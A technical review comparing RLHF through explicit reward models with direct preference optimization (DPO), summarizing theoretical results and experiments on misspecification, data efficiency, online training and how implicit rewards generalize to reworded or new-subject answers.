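Next, suppose the policy is too simple, with only one adjustable parameter. Raising it makes metric recipes more likely and US recipes less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. The logarithm of the mixture's probability is always the average of the logarithms for the other two. RLHF has an accurate reward model, so it moves the parameter nearly to its limit in one direction, since either direction gets rid of the mixture. If it moves towards metric recipes, say, the policy's value is 0.89. DPO leaves the parameter where it started, because the comparisons between metric recipes and mixtures push it towards metric, those between US recipes and mixtures push it equally hard towards US, and those between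 metric and US hold it in the middle. The policy's value therefore stays at 0.67.

DPO does better than RLHF if the policy is flexible but the reward model has only the dial. Such a reward model must score the mixture halfway between the metric and US recipes. People like those two equally, so the best-fitting reward model gives all three versions the same score, and RLHF gets no signal to change the policy. DPO doesn't use the reward model and finds the best policy.

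| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | RLHF 0.96, DPO 0.96 | RLHF 0.67, DPO 0.96 |
| **Policy class doesn't contain it** | RLHF 0.89, DPO 0.67 | with one dial each, both 0.67; otherwise either can win |

If neither class is adequate but they match, RLHF and DPO do equally well, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem. If they don't match, the result can depend on luck. For instance, a reward model might be able to represent only one ranking, with metric recipes first, mixtures second and US recipes last. This ranking is wrong, but it moves the dial away from the middle, which makes mixtures rarer and raises the value to 0.73. DPO represents people's preferences more accurately but stays at 0.67. Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which a richer reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO.

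Some developers use an online version of DPO, in which people or a scoring program compare new answers from the model as it trains. Shi and colleagues prove that this can't always make up for a policy that is too simple. In a version of the dial example, even a specially designed way of choosing new answers leaves DPO at the starting policy. But online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the policy and reward classes match and neither is adequate, because its comparisons concentrate on answers the current policy gives.

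They also tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, using the scores from an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze half of its layers, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and its scoring layer. With a weakened policy and the true reward, RLHF did better than online DPO. It did worse with a full policy and a weakened reward model, and also when both were weakened, which they attributed to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

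### Uneven comparisons

In the recipe example, DPO stays at the starting policy because every pair of versions comes up equally often. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can end up worse than the starting policy if some pairs come up more often than others. When no available policy fits all the preferences, DPO picks the one that fits best on average, weighting each pair of answers by how often people compared them.

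Suppose the user likes US recipes best, so that their reward is 3, while metric recipes have a reward of 2 and mixtures have a reward of 1. The policy still has a single dial and β is 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between metric recipes and mixtures, DPO turns the dial towards metric to fit them. It doesn't matter to the loss that this makes US recipes rarer, because hardly anyone compared those:

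| | Metric (reward 2) | US (reward 3) | Mixture (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly metric against mixture | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly metric against US | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |

In the second row, training on correct preferences has made the best answer the rarest and lowered the average reward. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward, because it maximizes reward minus a penalty for changing the policy, and leaving the policy unchanged keeps the original reward with no penalty.

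The starting model in this example gives each version a third of the time, so coverage is as good as it could be. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't enough to make DPO work. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes that the implicit rewards are accurate on the starting model's answers, and a policy with one adjustable parameter can't make them accurate here.

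Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a separate adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. These numbers account for preferences that the policy can't express, so training doesn't distort the policy to fit them. A penalty keeps the numbers from also accounting for preferences that the policy could express. In one test, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and then gave it exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. It answered 25% correctly before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered its score in several subjects, including biology and law.

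### How much data each method needs

With limited data, the two methods can differ even if both classes are adequate. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared them in a simple setting where the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the policy depends on a weighted sum of d_P features. They measured how far the average reward falls short of the highest possible. Both methods lose something because the penalty holds them back, an amount proportional to β. With n comparisons, they also have an error from limited data of about

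√(d_R / n) for RLHF

d_P / (βn) for DPO

A small β makes DPO's error larger, while a large β increases the loss from the penalty. The best compromise is a β of about √(d_P / n), which makes the total loss about √(d_P / n) too, so DPO loses its apparent advantage of an error that shrinks faster as n grows. Which method does better then depends mostly on whether the reward or the policy has more features. With a million comparisons, 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, the errors are about 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants.

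Nika and colleagues also consider the case where the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. RLHF then has an extra error that remains however much data developers collect. DPO has an extra error too, but developers can shrink it by lowering β as they collect more data.

Policies tend to be more complicated than rewards because a language model writes one token at a time. A reward model only has to score the finished answer, while a policy has to choose even the first token based on what is likely to follow. Suppose the starting model begins its answer with "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the first word doesn't itself affect the reward. After "yes", the starting model's continuation has a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. After "no", the reward is always 0. With β at 1, the best policy says "yes" 81% of the time. It has to learn a preference for "yes" that isn't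 in the reward function and that depends on how the starting model tends to continue after each word.

Shi and colleagues point out that developers have sometimes managed with a reward model much smaller than the policy, such as the 6-billion-parameter one OpenAI used in 2022 to train a 175-billion-parameter language model.

They then construct a task in which this difference provably makes DPO need more data, even though the reward model and the policy have the same number of features. Each answer has two tokens. The first token has d features, but only k of them affect the reward, so the reward function is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. The reward also depends on one feature of the second token. That feature is related to all d features of the first token, so the policy has to take them all into account when choosing the first token to anticipate the second. Learning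 the reward model therefore requires finding k nonzero weights among d, while learning the policy requires finding d weights, all of which may be nonzero.

Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the differences between rewards. With n comparisons, ignoring constants, it is

at most k log d / n for a reward model

at least d / n for the implicit reward of DPO

With d = 1,000 features, of which k = 10 matter, k log d is about 69. DPO's error is therefore about 14 times as large as the reward model's, and DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. With a million comparisons, the error is about 0.00007 for the reward model and 0.001 for DPO.

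These figures overstate the advantage of reward models, because the smaller error requires a method that in effect tries every set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. For a standard fast method, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error is at most about √(k log d / n). With a million comparisons this bound is 0.008, which is larger than DPO's error. The fast method may do better than its bound, but the lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least about d², and with that many comparisons the theorem doesn't show that a practical reward model would have a smaller error than DPO.

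The task is also highly artificial. The second token in every training answer repeats the first, both learners know in advance how the second token affects the reward, and the proof doesn't extend to answers of three or more tokens. Shi and colleagues expect the same general effect in longer answers, because the policy must always combine the reward with predictions of how the starting model would continue.

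How much this matters in practice depends on how sparse real preferences are. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its available features. With 1,000 features available, that would be 42 to 75 features, and even the impractical method would reduce the error by a factor of only about two to three.

In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large both as a reward model and with DPO on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. Some comparisons were about which answer was better and others about which was safer. As the number of comparisons fell, the explicit reward model did better than DPO on both kinds. This fits the theory, though it doesn't show that sparsity was the reason.

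## Do models trained through a reward model perform better than directly trained ones?

Models trained through a reward model perform better in most experiments, though a November 2026 study found that the two kinds performed about equally well. The advantage is puzzling when both methods train on the same comparisons, because the reward model then has no extra information about people's preferences. Part of the advantage may come from the reward model itself, and part from the new answers the language model writes during training.

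In 2023, DPO beat RLHF in one of Rafailov and colleagues' tests, although Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in that test was weak. Studies in 2024 mostly favoured RLHF. Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that it beat DPO when the reward signal was perfect, and Hamish Ivison and colleagues found that it could also do so with a good learned reward model. Fahim Tajwar and colleagues found that models did better when they trained on their own new answers than on a fixed dataset, as did Yunhao Tang and colleagues. But some of these comparisons changed several things at once. Xu and colleagues, for example, used a different loss function for each method.

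### The same data with and without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues tried to change as little as possible between the two methods. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. They first trained each model on about 117,000 example summaries, then used the resulting model as the starting point for both methods.

For the direct method, the researchers trained the starting model with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the other method, they trained a copy of the starting model as a reward model on the same comparisons. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. The researchers paired the highest-ranked summary with the lowest-ranked one and trained the language model on these new preference pairs, again with the DPO loss. Standard RLHF uses a reinforcement learning algorithm in the second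 stage, but using DPO let them keep the loss function, the settings and the number of training steps the same for both methods.

GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries of 600 posts with summaries written by people. The win rate is the share of posts for which it preferred the model's summary:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
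| DPO on human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on human comparisons, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Starting model, then pairs ranked by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO, then pairs ranked by the reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The reward model added about six points for both sizes of model. This difference is probably real, because chance alone shifts a win rate by about two points with 600 posts, and the figures combine three training runs. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the smaller model had already been trained on the human comparisons with DPO, yet a reward model trained on those same comparisons raised its win rate by almost ten points. A second pass of DPO with the same number of steps added only 2.5.

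GPT-4o's preferences don't seem to explain the result. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also measured how well each policy fitted the human comparisons, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The extra round with the reward model improved this score too. They had also spent a lot of time tuning DPO, which performed much better than in earlier work.

### Explanations that fell short

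In theory, both methods should have produced the same policy, because the reward model and the language model were nearly identical networks. Swamy and colleagues considered several reasons why the policies differed.

New answers might be valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues had concluded. Swamy and colleagues reject this without an experiment, arguing that no person judges the new answers. Given a reward model, a powerful enough computer could work out the best policy without the language model writing any new answers.

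Song and colleagues offer another possible explanation for the gap: DPO can't control the probability of answers missing from its data. This probably accounts for some of the gap in general, but their hybrid method, which adds the missing penalty, still fell short of full RLHF. SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't use the starting model, also does well on several benchmarks, and both methods in the summarization experiment used the same penalty.

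Xu and colleagues suggested that DPO is more likely to get stuck at a poor solution. That explanation is less natural when both methods use the same loss. A related possibility is that extra pairs make a good policy easier to find even if they contain no new information, just as filling in more cells makes a Sudoku easier even when the original cells already determine the answer. If so, adding more pairs should help further. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts for which the model wrote new summaries, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

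The gain from using a reward model was nearly as large when the data was less varied. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, and reward models might make better use of that variety. To test this, the researchers used a narrower set, in which the starting model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the better one. DPO on this set reached a win rate of 56.8%, and a further round with a reward model raised it to 65.2%, a gain of 8.4 points compared with 9.6 points with the human comparisons.

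The last of these explanations is that reward models are better at judging unfamiliar answers, as Tajwar and colleagues assume. The separate reward models did judge such answers better than the directly trained models did, but they also did better on new comparisons of the familiar kind. This leaves open why a reward model learns more from the same data.

### A simple judge for a complicated task

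Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the idea that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, most readers can tell when a summary leaves out a post's main point, even if they would struggle to write a good summary themselves.

A robot in a row of ten rooms illustrates how this could save data. Its charger is in one of eleven doorways, one at each end of the row and nine between the rooms. The robot needs a rule that sends it left or right from each room. There are 2^10 = 1,024 such rules, but only eleven, one for each possible charger location, lead to the charger from every room. Suppose the training data contain a single correct move, to the right from the fourth room. A learner that considers all 1,024 rules learns only what to do in that room. A learner that considers only the eleven can infer that the charger is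 further right, so the robot should also go right from the first three rooms.

RLHF restricts the choice of policy in a similar way. The first stage finds a reward function, which will be simple if simple functions are easier to learn. The second stage finds the best policy for that function, so RLHF chooses only among policies that are best for some simple reward function, while DPO has to choose among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the second stage works perfectly, RLHF gives the same result as choosing the policy from the smaller set that best fits the comparisons.

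A reward model built from the same network as the policy can represent just as many functions, so counting the possibilities, as in the row of rooms, gives neither method an advantage. The argument therefore needs a further assumption. Swamy and colleagues assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. Many experiments support this, though researchers disagree about why.

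Swamy and colleagues also tested whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A policy wrote up to 25 summaries of each post, and reward models of different sizes picked the best one. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion chose about as well as one with 6.9 billion. For a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a larger reward model made no noticeable difference. Larger policies, however, wrote better summaries.

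### Taking the gap away

If the explanation is right, reward models should stop helping when judging an answer is as hard as writing it. Swamy and colleagues created this situation in two ways.

They first made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and judged the summaries in the training pairs. The starting model had a win rate of 6.3%, DPO raised it to 21.9%, and a further round with a reward model raised it to 23.2%. The gain from the reward model was only 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 for full-length summaries.

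They then made judging harder by replacing people's preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. The model never saw the human summary. A perfect judge would have to memorise the human summary of every post, and anyone who had done that could get the highest score by copying them out, so judging is about as hard as writing. DPO scored 0.354, and the score was 0.352 after the round with a reward model. A second pass of DPO reached 0.358, so there was still some room for improvement.

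The explanation predicts both results, but they don't rule out other explanations. A reward model can't learn the contents of human summaries it has never seen, so in the ROUGE-L test it may have been too inaccurate to help. Shi and colleagues cite one of the results to support their own theory, that new comparisons do little for DPO when the policy is too limited to represent the best answer.

The explanation also predicts that the advantage will disappear with enough data, because the comparisons would then determine the right policy without a reward model. In the earlier version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the human comparisons, and the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points. They suggest that summarization would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains. If so, the experiment couldn't test the prediction.

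*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a directly trained model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to write them, contrary to what some researchers had assumed. The model's implicit reward for an answer depends on how much training has raised that answer's probability. If the probability of a correct answer rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its implicit reward goes up a lot, but the model will still almost never give that answer. In an experiment, directly trained models learned to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, but couldn't produce them.

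This weakens the claim that DPO needs more data because it has to learn the harder skill. It doesn't show that the finished policies should be equally good, since a model that can recognize good answers but not write them is a poor policy.

### Where the answers come from

One summarization result suggests that new answers matter more than Swamy and colleagues allow. When people had compared summaries from many different models, the reward model's advantage over DPO was 6.4 points, with both methods training the same starting model. When the starting model had written the summaries itself, the advantage was only 2 points. Swamy and colleagues don't find the smaller advantage surprising, because the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of summary. But it also suggests that much of the 6.4-point advantage came from training on the model's own answers. The comparison isn't conclusive,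 because GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the summaries in the second case.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied the effect of new answers more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own answers and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote them. In offline training, the starting model wrote all the answers. They updated the copy after every step in online training and after every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online training.

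Lanchantin and colleagues did this for two kinds of task. In mathematics, a program checked the model's final answer against the known one, and each preference pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution. For ordinary chatbot requests, which have no single right answer, an existing reward model picked the best and worst of several answers. They also tried Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above average.

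Math500 and NuminaMath are sets of mathematics problems, and the figures are percentages solved. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test chatbot answers, with GPT-4 models as judges:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
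| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | not tested | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Within each task, the same program or reward model judged the answers for every method, so having a separate judge can't explain why offline DPO did so much worse than the rest. The methods differed in whether the model trained on answers like the ones it currently gave. Those answers didn't have to be completely up to date, since an update every 100 steps was enough in mathematics and an update every 10 gave nearly all the benefit on AlpacaEval. Choosing between DPO and GRPO mattered less than choosing between old and new answers, and neither method was better on every test.

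The word "online" means different things in the two studies. Swamy and colleagues' model wrote all its new summaries in one batch before training on them, which Lanchantin and colleagues would count as offline. The studies therefore cover different stages of the same process. Swamy and colleagues found that models improved when they trained on their own answers, ranked by a reward model, instead of on people's comparisons of other models' answers. Lanchantin and colleagues found that models improved further when they kept replacing their own answers with new ones during training.

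Swamy and colleagues' argument that new answers contain no new information doesn't apply to the mathematics tasks, because the checking program reliably checks each new solution. It doesn't fully apply to the chatbot tasks either, because the reward model was trained on other data. Training on new answers requires a way to score them, and people can't label thousands of answers in the middle of a training run. A reward model may therefore be useful mainly because it can score answers that nobody has compared.

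Such a judge improves the policy only in the areas it covers, and it brings its own biases. The chatbot reward model favoured long answers, so answers grew longer during training, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to adjust for length when choosing which version of the model to keep. Online DPO on chatbot requests alone lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of task raised it to 57.3% and gave an Arena-Hard score of 57.1, compared with 50.4 for chatbot requests alone.

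### A comparison from 2026

The most recent large comparison found no clear winner. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, and separately on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 comparisons on more varied tasks. They tested DPO and two other direct methods, online versions of all three that used a reward model to judge new answers, and four reinforcement learning algorithms. GPT-5.2 compared the results with answers from the starting model:

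| Methods | Win rate after training on HH-RLHF | AlpacaEval win rate after training on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Three direct methods | 83.0% to 84.5% | 69.1% to 72.8% |
| The same three, online with a reward model | 81.2% to 83.4% | 68.9% to 74.8% |
| Four reinforcement learning algorithms | 80.9% to 84.6% | 69.2% to 74.2% |

The ranges overlap so much that the choice of method within a group mattered more than the choice between groups. The results differed somewhat under another judge, a reward model not used in the training. On HH-RLHF, it gave the direct methods an average score of 7.3, the online versions 8.1 and the reinforcement learning algorithms 8.4.

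The researchers had less reason to get the best results from these ten methods, which were only baselines for their own method, Ultra-DPO. Their study also used a different model, dataset and judge from those used by Swamy and colleagues, so it is hard to tell why the advantage of reward models disappeared. The stopping point may matter too. In a separate test, DPO had higher win rates than GRPO as long as both policies stayed close to the starting model.

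Ultra-DPO did better than all ten, with win rates of 87.8% and 78.4%. It trains a model on the human comparisons with DPO while the model also writes new answers and scores them with its own implicit reward. If other researchers confirm the result, it would mean a model can benefit from new answers without a separate reward model. He and colleagues caution that the method still depends on the quality and coverage of the human comparisons, and that performance gets worse if the model's own scores have too much weight.

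### What developers use

Developers use both approaches. Swamy and colleagues note that the most capable models of 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, were almost always trained through a reward model. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues described DPO and GRPO as the standard methods. DPO became popular for open-ended tasks because it is simple, while GRPO spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. For mathematics and programming, developers can often score answers with a program instead of learning a utility function.

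Researchers also use language models as judges, often ones larger than the model in training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on comparisons between its answers. The trained model's win rate against its untrained version rose from 54.6% with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% with 14 billion. The paper attributes the trend to a generation-verification gap that widens as models grow. These win rates are against untrained models, so they don't show whether DPO would have done as well.

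*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested how much better a judge has to be than the policy, which was a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With a judge of the same size trained on its own answers, the policy improved no more than with an untrained judge that had only received instructions. The main experiments used a judge with 32 billion parameters, and the paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy. In the summarization experiments, by contrast, a larger reward model didn't help, perhaps because mathematical answers are harder to judge than summaries. A larger judge also has knowledge that the smaller model lacks, so its success is less puzzling than that of a reward model trained from the same starting point on the same data.

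The paper also compared large judges trained on answers from the policy itself, a weaker model, or a stronger model. Each judge became more accurate on the kind of answers it had trained on, but only the judge trained on the policy's own answers led to a better policy.

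## Which ranks unfamiliar answers better, a separate reward model or the trained model itself?

A separate reward model usually ranks answers better when their wording is new, but the directly trained model sometimes does as well or better when the subject is new.

A language model trained with DPO can judge answers because it gives each one an implicit reward, which depends on how much training changed that answer's probability. Judges are usually tested on accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which they give the higher score to the answer that people (or a stronger model) preferred. Random guessing would be right on 50% of pairs.

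In theory, a separate reward model and the trained model itself could rank every pair of answers the same way. But preference data cover only some answers, so accuracy on unfamiliar ones shows which method better estimates the rest of the utility function.

### The same comparisons, tested on other data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made an early systematic comparison. They took three language models with two to seven billion parameters and trained each both ways on three sets of comparisons: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Arena, a collection of conversations in which users chose between two chatbots. They then tested each judge on new comparisons from its own training set and on five other datasets, which covered chat, question answering and summaries. Averaged over the three training sets, the accuracies were:

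| Starting model | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

On familiar datasets, the explicit reward model did better than the implicit one in 52% of the experiments, which is practically a tie. On unfamiliar datasets, it did better in more than 90%, by about three points on average and seven at most. But the change of dataset mattered more than the type of reward model, lowering the explicit models' scores by about ten points and the implicit models' by about 13.

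The datasets differ in both their prompts and their answers, so Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the answers separately, using Gemma 2B. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the same kind of prompts but used answers from a different language model. The implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model in both tests.

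The implicit reward was more accurate in a few cases. When Gemma 2B was trained on Arena, its implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the explicit reward model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another set of chatbot comparisons. When it was trained on HH-RLHF, the explicit model was five points more accurate on Nectar.

Lin and colleagues also used each judge to label new answers for further rounds of DPO. Gemma 2B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit judge and 11.1% with the implicit one.

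### Two ways to get a score from one network

Lin and colleagues measured the gap but didn't establish its cause. The two models can start from the same network and train on the same comparisons with the same loss, so *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* looks for the cause in the only remaining difference between them.

As a language model processes text, it computes a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that reflects much of the text's meaning. Its last layer turns these numbers into a probability for each possible next token. An explicit reward model replaces that layer with a linear head, a list of weights u, and its score is

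r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the hidden representation of the prompt x and the whole answer y. The implicit reward keeps the original last layer and uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

The researchers worked out how one small training step on one comparison changes the score of some other answer. To keep the formulas simple, they assumed that training adjusts only the last layer. For an explicit reward model,

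change in the new answer's score = η × g × h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

where η is the size of the step and g, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when the model is more wrong about the comparison. The new answer's score rises if its representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. Its exact words matter only through the representation, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer should rise too.

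The formula for the implicit reward compares every token of the new answer with every token of the two training answers. The new answer's score goes up where it has the same token as the preferred answer in a similar context. Its score is likely to go down where it has a different but interchangeable token, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making one word more likely leaves less probability for its synonyms.

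Suppose a user asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model can give four one-word answers. The only training comparison prefers "yes" to "no". For the explicit model, suppose that the hidden representation is a single number that measures agreement, and that training has raised the weight on it from 0 to 1. With β at 1, the two judges might end up like this:

| Answer | Starting probability | Probability after training | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
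|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| certainly | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.45 | 0.9 |
| nope | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.45 | −0.8 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.45 | −1.0 |

The explicit reward model and the trained model's implicit reward both score "yes" above "no" by 2, so they fit the comparison equally well. The explicit model also scores "certainly" well above "nope". The implicit reward is the same for both words because neither appeared in training, and shifting probability to "yes" reduced their probabilities by the same proportion.

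### A theorem about unseen words

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that the tie between "certainly" and "nope" is no accident. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Training adjusts only the last layer, by gradient descent in small enough steps.
- Every answer is a single token.
- Both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly.
- The test answers never appear in the training data.

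Under these conditions, both models eventually rank every training pair correctly. On the test pairs, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training, counting ties as half right, however good the hidden representations are. This is because the last layer has a separate row of weights for each token, and training never changes the rows for tokens that aren't in the data.

The explicit model can rank unfamiliar answers better, but only if the network's representations are suitable. The theorem guarantees that, after enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the set of weights that separates the preferred training answers from the rejected ones by the widest margin. If the network represented "certainly" and "nope" in nearly the same way, the theorem would guarantee very little.

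The assumption about unseen answers is essential. The paper cites Shawn Im and Yixuan Li's result that, under similar conditions, an implicit reward can generalize well to new prompts if the answers are the same as in training. A model that has learned to prefer "yes" to "no" for some statements may therefore rank those words correctly for new ones.

### Agreement in other words

The researchers then tested whether the theory's predictions hold when training adjusts the whole network and answers are longer than one token. They used statements about agreeableness from a dataset of personality questions. Preferred answers expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and rejected answers expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". There were four phrases of each kind and 80 training prompts. The test included paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean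 toward nope".

Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original phrases with 100% accuracy, averaged over four small language models. On the paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit rewards fell to about 2%.

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit rewards systematically ranked disagreement above agreement when the words were new. The formula for a training step suggests a possible reason. Training makes "yes" more likely in contexts like those of the preferred answers, which makes "certainly" less likely there. It also makes "no" less likely in contexts like those of the rejected answers, which leaves more probability for "nope". If each paraphrase begins somewhat like the original it replaces, the ranking reverses.

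The experiment shows how badly an implicit reward can fail, but typical failures may be less severe. Real preference data contain thousands of different answers, so most words in a new answer will have appeared in training.

### Explanations that don't fit

The experiment with Hamiltonian cycles counts against the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because the same model must also learn to write good answers. The researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia on 1,000 networks of ten points each, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. On 200 new networks, the explicit reward model was 98.0% accurate and the implicit reward 99.3%. Yet the directly trained model produced no correct routes in one attempt at each of the 1,200 networks.

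The result also fits the token-based explanation. Every answer in this task, right or wrong, lists the same ten numbers in a different order, so the test contained no unfamiliar tokens.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to test whether two other differences explained the explicit reward model's advantage. The first is that an explicit model normally uses the representation of the finished answer, while an implicit reward also depends on the representations of unfinished ones, which might be misleading. Explicit models kept their advantage when they used the average representation over the whole answer instead. The second is that implicit rewards use the starting model's probabilities, but implicit rewards without them did no better.

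### New wording and new subjects

A larger set of experiments used six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The researchers trained some judges on 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback and other judges on 1,000 comparisons of math solutions from RewardMATH. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the chat answers or translate them into French or Spanish, to change their wording but not their meaning. They also used the math and code sections of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

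They tested a third kind of judge as well, a generative reward model. This is a language model that gets the prompt and answer along with a question about whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability that it replies "Yes". The accuracies, averaged over the six language models, were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
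| Chat | Chat answers, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same set | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

The explicit models were more accurate on reworded answers, as the theory predicts. They were also ten points more accurate on new chat answers from the training distribution. The researchers suggest that even these answers differ from the training answers mostly in wording, since they tend to make similar points. Explicit models also produced a wider gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, which earlier work found useful in reinforcement learning.

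When both were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, however, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate than the explicit model. Most of the advantage came from RewardBench, where the implicit reward scored 73.7% on mathematics and 83.0% on code, compared with 51.3% and 75.4% for the explicit model. On RewardMATH, both scored about 59%.

After training on mathematics, the implicit reward again did much better on code, at 74.0% compared with 60.4% for the separate reward model. The average in the last row hides this gap because it also includes four chat tests, where both judges did slightly worse than guessing.

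According to the theory, explicit models should lose their advantage when the subject changes because similar representations no longer help much. The theory doesn't explain why implicit rewards should be better, and the paper leaves that question open.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage depends on the training data. They tested Gemma 2B on RewardBench's reasoning section, which also contains mathematics and code:

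| Training set | Comparisons in the set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 22,000 | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | 83.0% | 71.7% |

With UltraFeedback, the explicit model won by 11 points, though it lost with only 2,000 comparisons from the same source. (Lin and colleagues appear to have trained on about 100,000 of UltraFeedback's 340,000 comparisons.) The implicit reward won only with the smallest set, so it may have an advantage on new subjects mainly when preference data are scarce. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and judges, and nobody has varied only the amount of data to check.

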